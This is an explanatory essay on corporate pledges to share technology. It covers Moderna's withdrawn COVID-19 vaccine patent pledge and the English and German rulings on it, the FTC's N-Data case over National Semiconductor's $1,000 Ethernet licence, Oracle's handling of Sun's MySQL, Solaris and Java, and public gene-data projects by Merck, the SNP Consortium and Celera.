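In the English case, Mr Justice Meade decided whether Moderna's two patents were valid, and Mr Justice Richards decided what the pledge meant. According to the High Court's *Judgment Summary Mr Justice Meade Moderna v Pfizer* (2024), Pfizer and BioNTech admitted that they had infringed the patents if these were valid. On 2 July 2024, Meade upheld one patent and found the other invalid. Richards's judgment, published the same day, therefore determined the period for which Moderna could claim money.

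Under the Patents Act 1977, a company infringes a patent only if it acts without the owner's consent. Moderna argued that its pledge could not amount to consent for Pfizer and BioNTech, because they had always insisted that they were using their own technology and had started work before the pledge, so Moderna's patents had not hindered them. Richards rejected this because a manufacturer can honestly believe that it infringes no patent and be wrong. Moderna had also made its promise to anyone making pandemic vaccines, and in the same paragraph it acknowledged that vaccines already in development might use its patents.

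Richards treated Moderna's promise not to sue as consent to use the invention, because a patent is only a power to exclude. He accepted that such a promise is not always consent, since someone who promises not to sue a neighbour for borrowing a car may still object to the borrowing. His view was close to that of the American courts that treat promises not to sue as licences, although he concluded that Moderna could withdraw its consent.

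An older case creates some doubt about this part of the ruling. In *United Wire v Screen Repair Services*, a Court of Appeal judge wrote that consent "must mean contractual consent". Neither side had raised the case, but Richards found it and reasoned that the remark was not binding because the earlier court had not needed to decide the point. If a later court took the remark literally, a pledge without a contract would not count as consent in England.

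### When the pandemic ended

Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents "while the pandemic continues", without defining when the pandemic would end. In court it argued that the pandemic ended country by country, as soon as vaccine supply stopped limiting access. By that definition, the pledge expired in Britain in July 2021. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pandemic ended on 5 May 2023, when the World Health Organization (WHO) ended the international emergency it had declared in 2020.

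Richards found Moderna's reading unnatural, because a pandemic is by definition a worldwide problem. In October 2020, neither Europe nor the United States had authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, and nobody could be sure that one would work well enough to end the pandemic. But Moderna had not mentioned the WHO's declaration either. He concluded that the pledge had no clear end date, although he would choose the WHO's date if he had to pick one.

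This choice did not decide the case because Moderna withdrew the pledge between the two dates. The vagueness still counted against Pfizer and BioNTech when they claimed to have a contract. A company selling vaccine every day needs to know the day its sales will start to infringe, and nobody could have worked that out from the pledge.

### The forward-looking statements

American listed companies attach paragraphs about forward-looking statements to their press releases because of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Before the Act, shareholders often sued when a company's share price moved sharply, even if there was little sign that the company had done anything wrong. The Act gives companies a defence if they identify a statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. Much of the wording is standard text that companies reuse.

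Moderna had adapted the standard text to this statement by listing its "stance with respect to enforcement and licensing of its intellectual property rights" during and after the pandemic among its forward-looking statements. It described such statements as "neither promises nor guarantees", warned readers not to rely on them unduly, and said they reflected its expectations only on the day of publication. Richards concluded that Moderna had never made a binding promise and could change its mind while the pandemic was still going on.

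Pfizer and BioNTech answered that the warning was meant for investors. They also argued that Richards's reading would defeat the purpose of the pledge, since a manufacturer might spend heavily on a vaccine and then face a lawsuit when Moderna changed its mind. Richards replied that the pledge would still have been useful, because it showed manufacturers that Moderna would probably agree to a proper contract if they asked. Most readers would expect much more from a company's promise not to enforce its patents in an emergency, but Richards's reading does follow from the warning Moderna attached.

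### Why the pledge was not a contract

To keep their permission after March 2022, Pfizer and BioNTech had to show that Moderna had no right to withdraw it. They first argued that they had a contract with Moderna under Massachusetts law. Moderna objected that foreign law was irrelevant to a dispute about British patents. Richards held that English law decides whether there was consent, but that a foreign contract can be part of the evidence for it. Under rules Britain kept from the European Union, a contract that does not specify its governing law usually follows the law of the place where the party with the main obligation is based. Here that party was Moderna, which has its head office in Massachusetts.

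The alleged contract was unilateral, meaning that one side promises something in return for an act, as when someone offers a reward for finding a lost watch. Richards found that Moderna had made no offer, mainly because of its forward-looking paragraph. He then asked whether Pfizer and BioNTech would have accepted an offer if there had been one.

Roderick Ireland, a former chief justice of Massachusetts's highest court, testified that a person accepts an offer by doing the requested act while knowing of the offer. Timothy Murray, who writes a leading treatise on American contract law, thought this only creates a presumption of acceptance, which other evidence can rebut. For example, someone who returns a lost watch may be acting out of honesty rather than for the reward. Richards preferred Murray's account. Pfizer and BioNTech were making their vaccine anyway and had signed contracts to deliver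 it, and in court they did not claim to have relied on the pledge. Richards concluded that they had neither accepted an offer nor given Moderna anything in exchange.

### Why it was not a waiver

The second argument was that Moderna had waived its rights under US federal law. Its advantage was that a waiver can bind its maker even if nobody has relied on it. Pfizer and BioNTech had also planned to argue estoppel and implied licence, which both require some reliance, but dropped those arguments before the trial.

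They argued that Moderna had kept its right to sue over anything done after the pandemic, but had permanently given up its right to sue over anything done during it. Kathleen O'Malley, a former judge of the US appeals court that hears patent cases, supported this view. Donald Chisum, who writes the leading treatise on US patent law, opposed it. He was concerned that if a temporary promise counted as a waiver, anyone who could not prove reliance would call the promise a waiver instead of an estoppel or an implied licence.

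No American court had decided the point. Richards agreed with Chisum that the pledge was "at most a temporary forbearance to sue". An American court had described a waived right as "gone beyond recall", whereas Moderna would recover all its rights once the pandemic ended. Richards added that even if the pledge had been a waiver, Moderna could retract it until someone had materially changed position in reliance on it. He found that Moderna had retracted it on 7 March 2022. In any case, a defence under American law would not make consent irrevocable under English law.

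This part of the judgment is the least reliable guide to American law. Richards wrote that he might well have accepted O'Malley's reading if it had been better supported, and American judges are free to disagree with him.

### Sales before and after 7 March 2022

The ruling gave Pfizer and BioNTech more time than Moderna had argued for, but much less than they wanted.

| End of the pledge in Britain | Supported by | Time covered from 8 October 2020 |
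|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Moderna | about 9 months |
| 7 March 2022 | High Court | 17 months |
| 5 May 2023 | Pfizer and BioNTech | almost 31 months |

Pfizer could lawfully sell a dose of its vaccine in Britain in February 2022, but selling an identical dose in April infringed Moderna's patent. Rivals' sales were infringing by the day after Moderna published its update. Moderna did not have to give any notice, because Richards held that only a contract would have required it.

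Moderna had not claimed damages for the earlier sales, but it had reserved the right to argue that damages for later sales should reflect the head start its rivals had gained by infringing before March 2022. Richards found that Moderna had consented to the earlier sales, so they did not infringe, and this argument therefore seems to have lost its basis.

### Did boilerplate cut the pledge short?

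Contreras (2024), in *Moderna’s U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, welcomed the finding that the pledge was valid but thought Richards had given far too much weight to the forward-looking paragraph. He believed the paragraph almost certainly played no part in Moderna's original thinking, and that the pledge should have lasted until the WHO ended the emergency, 14 months later. He warned that letting companies retract pledges at will would weaken confidence in the pledges that industries from telecommunications to agriculture depend on.

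Contreras is right about where such paragraphs come from, but this one was less routine than he suggests because Moderna had added its patent policy to the list. Under English and Massachusetts law, the words mean what a reasonable reader would understand them to mean, regardless of what Moderna intended. The 1995 Act also did not require Moderna to describe its pledge as a forecast. Moderna could have limited the warning to its business prospects.

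Pfizer and BioNTech would probably have lost even without the paragraph. Moderna might then have made an offer, but by Richards's reasoning the companies would still not have accepted it. His reasons for rejecting a waiver did not depend on the paragraph, and he held that consent can ordinarily be withdrawn. The companies' bigger problem was that they gave nothing in return for the pledge and did not claim to have relied on it.

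Contreras has a more promising argument about reliance. Even if Pfizer would have made its vaccine anyway, he reasons, it would have set a different price had it expected to owe Moderna a royalty, and that could support an estoppel. Pfizer and BioNTech did not make this argument in London. Any price they had agreed before October 2020 could not have reflected the pledge, and they may also have been reluctant to claim that they had relied on Moderna's promise while insisting that the technology was their own. A small manufacturer that built a factory because of the pledge would have a stronger case, though Moderna would no doubt quote its warning against undue reliance.

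### What a stronger pledge would have needed

Richards's reasoning makes it fairly easy to see how Moderna could have written a pledge that lasted until the end of the pandemic.

| Problem in the 2020 pledge | Wording that would have addressed it |
|---|---|
| Moderna listed the pledge among its forward-looking statements | Exclude the pledge from that paragraph and state that Moderna intends to be legally bound |
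| Nobody could tell when the pandemic period would end | End the pledge on a fixed date, or when the WHO declares the emergency over |
| Moderna could withdraw without notice | Rule out withdrawal before that date, or require a year's notice |
| Making vaccines did not show acceptance | Let manufacturers accept by signing a short form, including those already making vaccines |
| Manufacturers gave nothing in exchange | Ask for a small fee, or a matching promise about their own patents |

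Calling the pledge "irrevocable" would have made it look more like an offer, but would not have solved the problem of acceptance. A form for companies to sign would have solved it. The form could have stated that signing did not admit infringement, which would have given companies confident in their own technology less reason to refuse. But some manufacturers would never have signed, and they would have got less from a pledge that required signing than from a promise to everyone.

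The same difficulty could affect the pledges by IBM and Tesla. Neither company requires users to sign anything. If an English court followed Richards, a company that knew about one of those pledges but would have built the same product anyway might struggle to show that it had a contract, even though IBM and Tesla called their promises irrevocable.

### Appeals and rulings elsewhere

The later English rulings left Richards's judgment unchanged. The Court of Appeal's *ModernaTX v Pfizer and others* (2025), decided on 1 August, dealt only with whether the patent that Meade had upheld was valid. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that an earlier patent application from the University of Pennsylvania had already disclosed the invention or made it obvious, but the court dismissed their appeal. On 8 December, the UK Supreme Court refused BioNTech permission to appeal further on validity (*BioNTech Manufacturing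 GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others*, 2025). Klos (2025), in *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*, had reported in August that the dispute over the pledge was over in Britain, leaving Moderna to seek damages in separate proceedings.

The regional court in Düsseldorf (Landgericht Düsseldorf) reached the same result as Richards on the pledge. According to its press release of 5 March 2025, *Patentkammer gibt Klage von Moderna gegen Pfizer/BioNTech statt*, Pfizer and BioNTech admitted using the patent but claimed they had permission until May 2023. The judges held that Moderna had revoked its permission with the March 2022 update. They ordered the two companies to disclose their use of the patent, their prices and their profits, and found them liable for damages. The ruling fits the German doctrine of simple consent, under which users lose protection once the owner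 withdraws consent.

Pfizer and BioNTech appealed. In August 2025 Klos expected the higher court in Düsseldorf to wait for the European Patent Office, which had scheduled a hearing on the patent's validity for September 2026. If the office revokes the patent, Moderna's claim in Germany will fail however the court interprets the pledge. In 2023 a court in The Hague found that the invention was not new and revoked the Dutch part of the patent, and Moderna appealed. Moderna also sued in Belgium and Ireland.

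The US case has also turned first to whether Moderna's patents are valid. Fierce Pharma's *With EU agency's ruling, Moderna tallies a win in vaccine patent war* reported that a federal judge in Massachusetts had paused Moderna's lawsuit so the patent office's appeal board could examine the company's patents. On 5 March 2025, the day of the Düsseldorf ruling, the board found all the challenged claims in two of them unpatentable, according to Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna's mRNA Patents Unpatentable* (2025). Noonan reported that the decision was on appeal as of July 2026.

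No American court is known to have ruled on the pledge. If Moderna's lawsuit resumes, a federal judge may have to choose between O'Malley's and Chisum's views of waiver, this time as a question of American law. Pfizer and BioNTech could also try to prove the reliance on price that Contreras describes, which they did not try to do in London.

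## Promises after a sale: Ethernet patents and Sun's software

Moderna withdrew its promise while it still owned the patents, but a pledge can also fail when the technology is sold to a buyer who wants more from it than the seller did. In 1994 the chipmaker National Semiconductor offered to license its Ethernet patents for $1,000, and two later owners demanded far more until the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) intervened. In 2010 Oracle bought Sun Microsystems, a computer company that had shared much of its software. Oracle kept the main promise it had made to get the purchase approved, but within seven months it ended Sun's open development of the Solaris operating system.

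### A $1,000 licence for Ethernet

Ethernet is the standard way to connect computers by cable. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) maintains the standard, and in the early 1990s one of its working groups was preparing a version ten times faster. Customers already owned millions of the older connections, so the group wanted new equipment to work with old. National had a technique for this called NWay, which lets the devices at either end of a cable exchange information and configure themselves to work together.

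National told the group that it had applied for a patent. The group was also considering rival techniques and could have left the feature out. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2008), National's representatives announced at IEEE meetings that the company would license NWay to anyone for a single payment of $1,000. National confirmed this in a letter of 7 June 1994. If the IEEE adopted a standard based on NWay, any company could buy a licence at that price to make and sell products that followed the standard. Some members relied on the price when they voted for NWay, and the IEEE published the standard in 1995. The offer also helped National by easing worries about cost, speeding up the standard and increasing sales of its own products.

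### Vertical Networks raises the price

In 1998 National transferred the patents to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by former National employees. National gave Vertical a copy of the 1994 letter, and their contract made the transfer subject to existing licences and any "encumbrances" from IEEE standards. Vertical's patent lawyer, Alan Loudermilk, acknowledged in writing that National had told him about these.

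By late 2001 the dot-com crash had left Vertical short of money, and manufacturers no longer had a practical alternative to NWay. On 27 March 2002 Vertical wrote to the IEEE that it would license the patents on reasonable terms at its "then current royalty rates", and that this assurance would supersede National's. It did not mention the $1,000. Vertical then listed about 64 target companies and demanded that many of them pay a fee for each unit sold. It expected the patents to bring in more than $20 million a year, whereas under National's offer the companies would have paid a one-time total of about $64,000.

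Vertical refused the $1,000 payments that several companies sent, and it sued or threatened companies that would not pay more. In late 2003 it assigned the patents to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), a licensing company that Loudermilk owned and ran, and then closed. N-Data also rejected requests for the $1,000 licence.

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how much the two companies had collected. The complaint alleged that several companies had paid far more than $1,000. Majoras (2008), in *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras*, countered that only three companies had signed licences, all with Vertical, and that only one had paid materially more than National's price.

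### Why nobody already had a licence

National had promised to offer a licence, and no company had asked for one before 2002. A manufacturer that paid $1,000 in 1998 would have held a permanent licence that also bound Vertical and N-Data. Because none had, Vertical could argue that the letter was only an offer, which it was free to change.

N-Data's lawyers, Melamed and Ewalt (2008), developed this defence in *Public Comments of Negotiated Data Solutions, LLC*. They pointed out that the IEEE had not expressly made such letters irrevocable until January 2002, and had not said whether the new rule covered old letters. The IEEE's patent administrator had rejected Vertical's first draft and asked for changes, but had then posted the revised letter without objecting to the price. Other companies had also worsened their terms. For FireWire, another standard for connecting devices, Apple had replaced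 a one-time fee of a few thousand dollars with a royalty of $1 per port.

The FTC (2008) replied that two of N-Data's three examples involved no change in royalties, and that posting a letter is not the same as approving it. The IEEE Standards Association (2008) confirmed that it takes no position on whether a royalty is reasonable. It also described the 2002 rule as clarifying a duty that had always been implicit.

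The FTC had the stronger argument. Members of a standards body cannot rely on a price when choosing between technologies if the owner may raise it afterward. Still, N-Data was right that a manufacturer could have protected itself for a trivial sum. Manufacturers had little reason to do so while the owner was not asking for payment, and Majoras suspected that most preferred to infringe and risk paying small damages.

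### The FTC's legal theory

N-Data's lawyers wrote that the FTC first pursued the matter as an antitrust case. That case was hard to make because American law punishes companies for gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and nobody claimed that National had deceived the IEEE in 1994. National had gained its market power honestly, and Vertical and N-Data had then acquired that power and used it to ask for more money.

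The FTC therefore relied only on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which also bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008) argued that N-Data had violated both bans.

An unfair method of competition must be coercive or oppressive, and it must harm competition in some way. The FTC argued that demanding higher royalties from companies that cannot switch is inherently coercive. The harm was the higher price of using NWay and the risk that companies would stop trusting industry standards.

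The ban on unfair practices comes from consumer protection. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits. Its main precedent concerned Orkin, a pest-control company that had promised customers a fixed annual fee for life and later raised it. The FTC treated the manufacturers as consumers of NWay and saw the same pattern of an open-ended price promise followed by a surprise increase.

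The FTC stressed that merely breaking a commitment would not violate either part of Section 5. It relied on the facts that National's promise had influenced the choice of a standard and that the industry was now locked in. This reasoning would be hard to apply to IBM's and Tesla's pledges, since neither was meant to persuade a standards body to adopt the company's patents.

### The two dissents

The commissioners approved the settlement three to two in January 2008. Majoras, the chairman, objected that many contracts require one side to invest in ways that leave it exposed, and that the majority had not explained when exploiting that exposure becomes an unfair method of competition. She also opposed using consumer law to protect large computer manufacturers, which could have accepted the 1994 offer. Orkin's customers, by contrast, had signed contracts and done all they could.

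In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, Kovacic (2008) was concerned that the case could lead to private lawsuits under state law. Many states have their own versions of the FTC Act, their courts often follow the FTC's decisions, and some allow private parties to claim triple damages. The majority had argued that a case based only on Section 5 was unlikely to lead to such claims under federal antitrust law. Kovacic also complained that the majority had not explained why it needed two theories. He suspected that it had relaxed its standards because N-Data had made clear it would not fight the case.

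The three commissioners in the majority answered in the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008) that Section 5 does not distinguish between large and small businesses, and that not every manufacturer using NWay was large. They were more worried about what would happen if N-Data's conduct became normal. A respected company might make a promise, leave the business, and sell its patents to a buyer with less interest in keeping the promise.

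Majoras's objection is strong against the first theory, because a higher price alone does not show that competition has suffered. But the dissents offer little help to a manufacturer that entered the market years after the vote, had no contract with National, and found NWay built into every network. It could have relied on the 1994 letter in court, but only by accepting the cost and risk of a patent suit.

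### What the order required

The FTC made the settlement final on 22 September 2008. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, N-Data had to do the following:

- offer a company the $1,000 licence before enforcing the patents against it;
- make a second offer, at $35,000, if the company let 120 days pass and N-Data then sued;
- transfer the patents only as a group, to a single buyer that agreed in writing to be bound by the order;
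- honour promises that earlier owners of any of its other intellectual property had made to standards bodies, if the bodies had adopted the standards concerned.

A company that ignored both offers lost the order's protection against a higher price. The IEEE Standards Association saw the increase to $35,000 as a compromise rather than a general rule. The order runs until September 2028, although the two main US patents were due to expire in 2014.

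Vertical and N-Data had revoked the offer for past users by pursuing companies that had built NWay into their products while the offer stood. The FTC's order restored the offer almost completely. It added a 120-day deadline that National had not set, but the FTC left companies free to argue in court that the 1994 letter still entitled them to a licence.

N-Data did not admit breaking the law, and no court reviewed the FTC's theory. N-Data had told the agency's staff in 2005 that it was willing to return to the 1994 terms, and described itself as too small to litigate. A wealthier owner might have fought the case and possibly won.

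### Oracle's ten commitments on MySQL

Sun, Oracle, Cisco and IBM jointly commented on the FTC's settlement in the N-Data case. In 2009 Oracle agreed to buy Sun for $7.4 billion, and the European Commission examined how the purchase would affect MySQL, an open-source database that Sun owned. Oracle sold the leading commercial database, so it might have had reason to neglect a free competitor.

Sun published MySQL under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Companies that wanted to keep their own code private could buy a commercial licence instead. Makers of storage engines, components that plug into MySQL and manage how it stores data, were especially affected because Oracle would now control the commercial licences they depended on.

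On 14 December 2009 Oracle (2009) published ten commitments, to last until the fifth anniversary of the purchase.

| Subject | What Oracle promised |
|---|---|
| Storage engines | Keep the plug-in interface available and documented; not claim that an engine must be under the GPL because it uses the interface; extend existing commercial licences on the same terms, until 10 December 2014 at the latest |
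| Future versions | Keep improving MySQL under the GPL, and release an improved free edition alongside each improved paid edition |
| Research | Spend more in each of the next three years than the $24 million Sun had spent in its last financial year |
| Support | Sell commercial licences without compulsory support, and let customers renew support yearly or for longer |
| Advice and documentation | Fund one advisory board for customers and another for makers of storage engines, and keep the reference manual free |

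The statement ended with a warning much like Moderna's. Oracle listed "shall", "commits" and "will" among the words that marked its forward-looking statements, and told readers not to rely unduly on them. An ordinary MySQL user would therefore have had trouble enforcing the commitments in court. Storage engine makers who already had contracts with Sun were better placed, because Oracle promised to write two of the commitments into contracts with them. CDRinfo's *European Commission Unconditionally Approves Oracle's Acquisition of Sun* reported that Oracle had made them binding offers by January 2010.

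### Approval without conditions

The Commission called the announcement "an important new element" in its review (European Commission (2009)) and approved the purchase on 21 January 2010. It issued its decision, *Oracle/Sun Microsystems* (European Commission (2010)), under Article 8(1) of the EU merger regulation, which approves a deal without conditions. If the Commission had attached the commitments as conditions under Article 8(2), it could have fined Oracle for breaking them, but instead it gave them weight as evidence of how Oracle would behave. In *EC's Oracle, Sun text sets out 'self-enforcing' pledges despite 'striking' anticompetitive evidence*, Nelson (2010) drew attention to how heavily the Commission had relied on the commitments. The Commission also reasoned that forks of MySQL could grow into competitors.

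Michael Widenius, who had co-founded MySQL and started a fork called MariaDB, thought the commitments were nearly worthless. On his blog, Monty Says (2009), he argued that an honest promise to storage-engine makers would have been a permanent, irrevocable exception attached to the code of each release. Oracle's promise expired after five years, when, he wrote, "the gloves are off." DBMS2's *Oracle lifts the cloud hanging over MySQL storage engine vendors* viewed the commitments much more favorably, but agreed that this promise should have had no time limit. Widenius appealed against the approval, and Wolters Kluwer's *A few thoughts on Oracle's Sun takeover and Widenius appeal* said the appeal seemed to focus mainly on the commitments.

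Widenius was right about the drafting, but his prediction was too pessimistic. Oracle released new versions of MySQL under the GPL throughout the five years. In 2011 it added features that only paying customers received, including one for handling many connections at once. The commitments allowed this because Oracle had promised to improve both editions, not to keep them equal. Oracle therefore kept its main promise, which was to continue releasing improved versions under the GPL. The research budget was harder for outsiders to check than the releases.

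The five years ended in January 2015, but Oracle kept developing both the free and the paid edition of MySQL. More than a decade later, its newsletter for MySQL users announced version 9.7, with additions to both. An expired promise cannot explain this, but Oracle had a commercial reason to continue, since it earned money from the paid edition and closing the free one would have sent users to MariaDB. Just two years after the announcement, 451 Research's *Reconsidering Oracle's antitrust commitments to MySQL* asked whether the commitments had mattered as much in practice as they had seemed to.

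### The end of OpenSolaris

Oracle made no comparable promise about Solaris, Sun's version of the Unix operating system. Sun had begun publishing the Solaris source code in 2005 under the CDDL, an open-source licence. It developed the system in public under the name OpenSolaris, with outside contributors and an elected board.

After the purchase closed in January 2010, the board struggled to get answers from Oracle about the project's future. According to an internal memo that leaked in August, Oracle would stop publishing code as its engineers wrote it and would release open-source updates only after each full commercial version of Solaris. The board dissolved itself ten days after the leak. Oracle shipped Solaris 11 in November 2011 but did not follow it with the promised release of its source code.

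Sun's contributors had signed an agreement that gave Sun joint ownership of the code they wrote. Oracle inherited those rights and could use the contributors' work in a closed product, but it could not withdraw the CDDL from code that Sun had already published. Oracle ended Sun's policy of open development, and its own plan to publish code after each commercial release lapsed. Developers had started a fork called illumos shortly before the memo leaked, and it has continued from the last open version.

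### Sun's welcome for Android

Sun had also created Java, a programming language with a large library of ready-made functions. Programmers call these functions through short standard declarations, which are part of Java's application programming interface (API). When Google built Android, its phone operating system, it wanted Java programmers to be able to use the commands they knew. It discussed a licence with Sun in 2005 and 2006, but the talks failed. Google then copied about 11,500 lines of declarations and wrote its own code to carry out the functions.

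On 5 November 2007, the day Google announced Android, Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, offered Google "heartfelt congratulations" on his company blog. Sun never sued Google over Android, but Oracle did in August 2010, less than seven months after buying Sun, and eventually sought about $9 billion.

Google argued at the first trial, in 2012, that Sun's conduct barred the claim. The jury found that Sun or Oracle had acted in a way that would reasonably lead Google to believe it needed no licence, but that Google had not proved it relied on that conduct when it decided to use the declarations. Reliance was hard to show because Google had chosen its design before Schwartz congratulated it. Pfizer and BioNTech faced a similar difficulty over Moderna's pledge.

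The judge, William Alsup, found that congratulations were neither an implied licence nor a waiver. He did not need to decide on estoppel, because he ruled that copyright did not protect the declarations. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2014, and the remaining dispute was about fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

Google won in the Supreme Court in April 2021, by six votes to two, on fair use alone. The justices assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the declarations. They held that Google had taken only what programmers needed to apply their skills to a new kind of device, and that the copied lines made up 0.4% of the Java API code at issue. A defendant can win on fair use even if the owner objected from the start, so the decision did not give Schwartz's welcome the force of a promise.

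Schwartz's blog post had given Google no legal rights, but his testimony helped its case. He said Android was not the reason Sun had failed to build a successful smartphone, and the Supreme Court cited this when it considered whether Google's copying had harmed the market for Java.

### When a promise follows the asset

| Promise | Who made it | What bound the new owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
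| $1,000 licence for NWay | Earlier owner | An FTC order, six years after Vertical repudiated the offer | Revoked for past users, then restored |
| MySQL under the GPL | The new owner | No condition of the merger approval | Kept for five years, and continued afterwards |
| Open development of Solaris | Earlier owner | The CDDL, for published code only | Revoked for the future |
| Sun's welcome for Android | Earlier chief executive | Nothing | Oracle sued, and Google won on fair use |

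Only the licence for the published Solaris code continued automatically under the new owner, because Sun had already granted it. National's letter would have had the same effect for any company that accepted its offer in time. Oracle made the MySQL commitments itself, while a regulator was waiting for an answer, so they did not have to survive a sale. Sun's open development and its friendliness towards Android were management policies, and they ended when Oracle took control.

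Contreras notes that because N-Data settled, it remains unclear whether contract law or antitrust law obliges a buyer of patents to honour an earlier owner's pledge. The question came up again in 2011, when Nortel, a bankrupt telecommunications company, proposed to sell about 4,000 patents "free and clear" of other parties' interests. Several manufacturers and the IEEE feared that this would cancel Nortel's promises to standards bodies. The consortium that bought the patents, which included large manufacturers, agreed to honour the promises, so no court had to decide the question.

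Standards bodies can reduce the risk with their own rules. The IEEE Standards Association pointed out that if a sale erased a promise, owners would have a reason to sell any patent covered by one. Since 2006 it has required owners to tell a buyer about the promise and to make the buyer bind any later buyer to it, and has forbidden them to sell patents in order to escape a promise. Contreras found that most standards bodies still had no such rule by 2015. Even where one exists, the original owner may have closed by the time a later buyer breaks the promise. Although National warned Vertical in writing and in the contract, manufacturers still needed the FTC to get the $1,000 licence back.

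Contreras suggests that Congress could back his proposed registry by amending the Patent Act to require anyone who buys a patent to honour the pledges already registered for it. The amendment would have covered National's letter if National had registered it, but it would not have helped the Solaris developers, who wanted Oracle to keep publishing new code as its engineers wrote it.

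## Public gene data: Merck, the SNP Consortium and Celera

National and Sun made promises that later owners could abandon. In the 1990s, Merck and other drug companies chose a more durable way to share. They paid scientists to collect gene data and published it, so that nobody could patent it. Celera Genomics, which set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome, also promised to publish, but its business was selling the same data. It released its sequence under restrictions in 2001 and put it in a public database only in 2004.

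### Why Merck paid for a public gene index

In the early 1990s, researchers learned to find genes quickly by reading short fragments of active genes, called expressed sequence tags. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) filed test patent applications on such fragments, and companies began building private databases of them. A drug company studying one disease risked needing licences from many owners, any of whom could block the work, a situation legal scholars call an anticommons.

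Merck and Washington University in St. Louis announced the Merck Gene Index, a public collection of gene fragments, in September 1994, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive. The fragments went into GenBank, the NIH's free database. BioWorld reported that a delivery of 15,000 sequences made the partners one of the world's three largest public contributors. By 1998 the project had published more than 800,000 sequences.

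In *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (2004), the law professor Robert Merges calls this a "property-preempting investment", meaning that a company pays to create information and gives it away so that no rival can own it. Companies had long published inventions they did not think worth patenting, as IBM did in a bulletin from 1958. Merck went further by paying for research whose main purpose was publication. It spent several million dollars on data that its competitors could use for free, because it regarded gene sequences as inputs to its research and expected to earn its money from drugs.

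Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, suggests a second motive. Free data would let university scientists do the basic research at public expense, and drug companies could turn the results into products. At least two companies were also well ahead of Merck in collecting fragments, Eisenberg notes, and a company that is losing a race for patents has the most to gain from making them unavailable to everyone.

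Eisenberg doubted that the index would prevent patents on whole genes. A company could combine a published fragment with its own private data, complete the gene and apply for a patent on it. Merges was more optimistic, citing an assessment that the patent office had granted only about 2,000 patents on full-length genes and that public databases would reduce the number of future patents. That count does not show how much Merck contributed, because the Human Genome Project, an international public effort, was publishing sequences too.

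### Sharing the cost of the SNP map

By the late 1990s drug companies had a similar worry about single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where one letter of DNA differs between people. Some SNPs indicate who is likely to develop a disease or react badly to a drug. Genset, a French company, had reportedly begun applying to patent them. In April 1999 ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, formed the SNP Consortium to publish 300,000 SNPs. The trust put up $14 million of an estimated $45 million, according to Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*. IBM and Motorola also joined.

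*The Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Consortium* (Morgan, 2003), a recollection from the Wellcome Trust's side, gives other reasons the companies cooperated. Glaxo had estimated that a map of 150,000 SNPs would cost it $250 million, and without cooperation every company would have needed its own. If the companies had shared a map only among themselves, they might have broken American antitrust law. Eisenberg adds that they also hoped regulators would more readily accept genetic tests based on markers that outside scientists could check.

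The consortium mapped about 1.25 million SNPs on a budget of $44 million, or about $35 each, compared with Glaxo's estimate of almost $1,700 each. It released them roughly every three months to members and the public at the same time, so no member gained a head start.

### Patent filings that kept the data free

The consortium did not publish a SNP until it had mapped it, meaning that it had found the SNP's position in the genome. It feared that releasing unmapped SNPs would help other companies to patent them. But while it waited, someone else might discover and patent the same SNP. It dealt with this through a device in American patent law called a statutory invention registration:

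1. The consortium filed a patent application describing the new SNPs.
2. It mapped them while the application was still secret.
3. It converted the application into a registration, which meant giving up any right to a patent, and the patent office published it without examining it.

The published registration counted as existing knowledge from the day of the original filing. If the consortium filed in January and published in April, a company that discovered the same SNP in February could not patent it. An ordinary publication in April would have come too late to stop that company. The delay also left rivals unsure which SNPs were still worth patenting.

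Scientists who needed the data immediately had to wait or pay for a private collection. The consortium also had less protection outside the United States because, as Merges notes, other major patent systems did not recognise the earlier date and protected it only from the day of publication.

### Celera's first promise

Celera began as a venture between the geneticist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines. In June 1998, before the company had a name, Venter told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that it planned to release data into the public domain at least every three months, and the complete human sequence when the project ended in three years. The company would make money from online access, software and a database for drug companies, and would patent between 100 and 300 gene targets. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project,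 told the same hearing that scientists feared this commitment might weaken under business pressure.

The pressure came partly from the public project, whose scientists had agreed in 1996 to post new sequences within 24 hours. Celera could add those sequences to its own. As Eisenberg observed, a rival that keeps its data secret always knows at least as much as one that publishes. Quarterly releases would have removed that advantage and given away what Celera's customers were paying for.

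Celera did not make the data releases it had promised. Some early subscribers saw updates in late 1999 and 2000, but most of the data first came out in 2001, according to *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012).

By April 2000 the promise had changed. Venter told the subcommittee that Celera would release the whole sequence free on its own website once it was complete (Venter 2000, *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*). Celera would place "no restrictions on how scientists can use this data" and would seek only the kind of legal protection that Europe gives databases, to stop other companies from reselling it. Five drug companies were already subscribing. Venter compared Celera to a newspaper, which nobody accuses of secrecy for charging its readers. The comparison leaves out Celera's earlier promise to put its data in the public domain every three months.

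### The exception in *Science*

Genome Biology (2000) explained that the journal *Science* had always required authors to place their data in a public database. In December 2000 *Science* agreed to let Celera keep the human genome on its own website. Smaglik (2000) reported that publicly funded scientists could download up to a million letters of DNA without signing anything, but privately funded ones had to agree not to commercialise their results or redistribute the data. Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* described the academic limit as a million letters a week. At that rate, copying all three billion letters would have taken more than 57 years. Celera also offered the data on a free DVD to anyone who accepted its terms.

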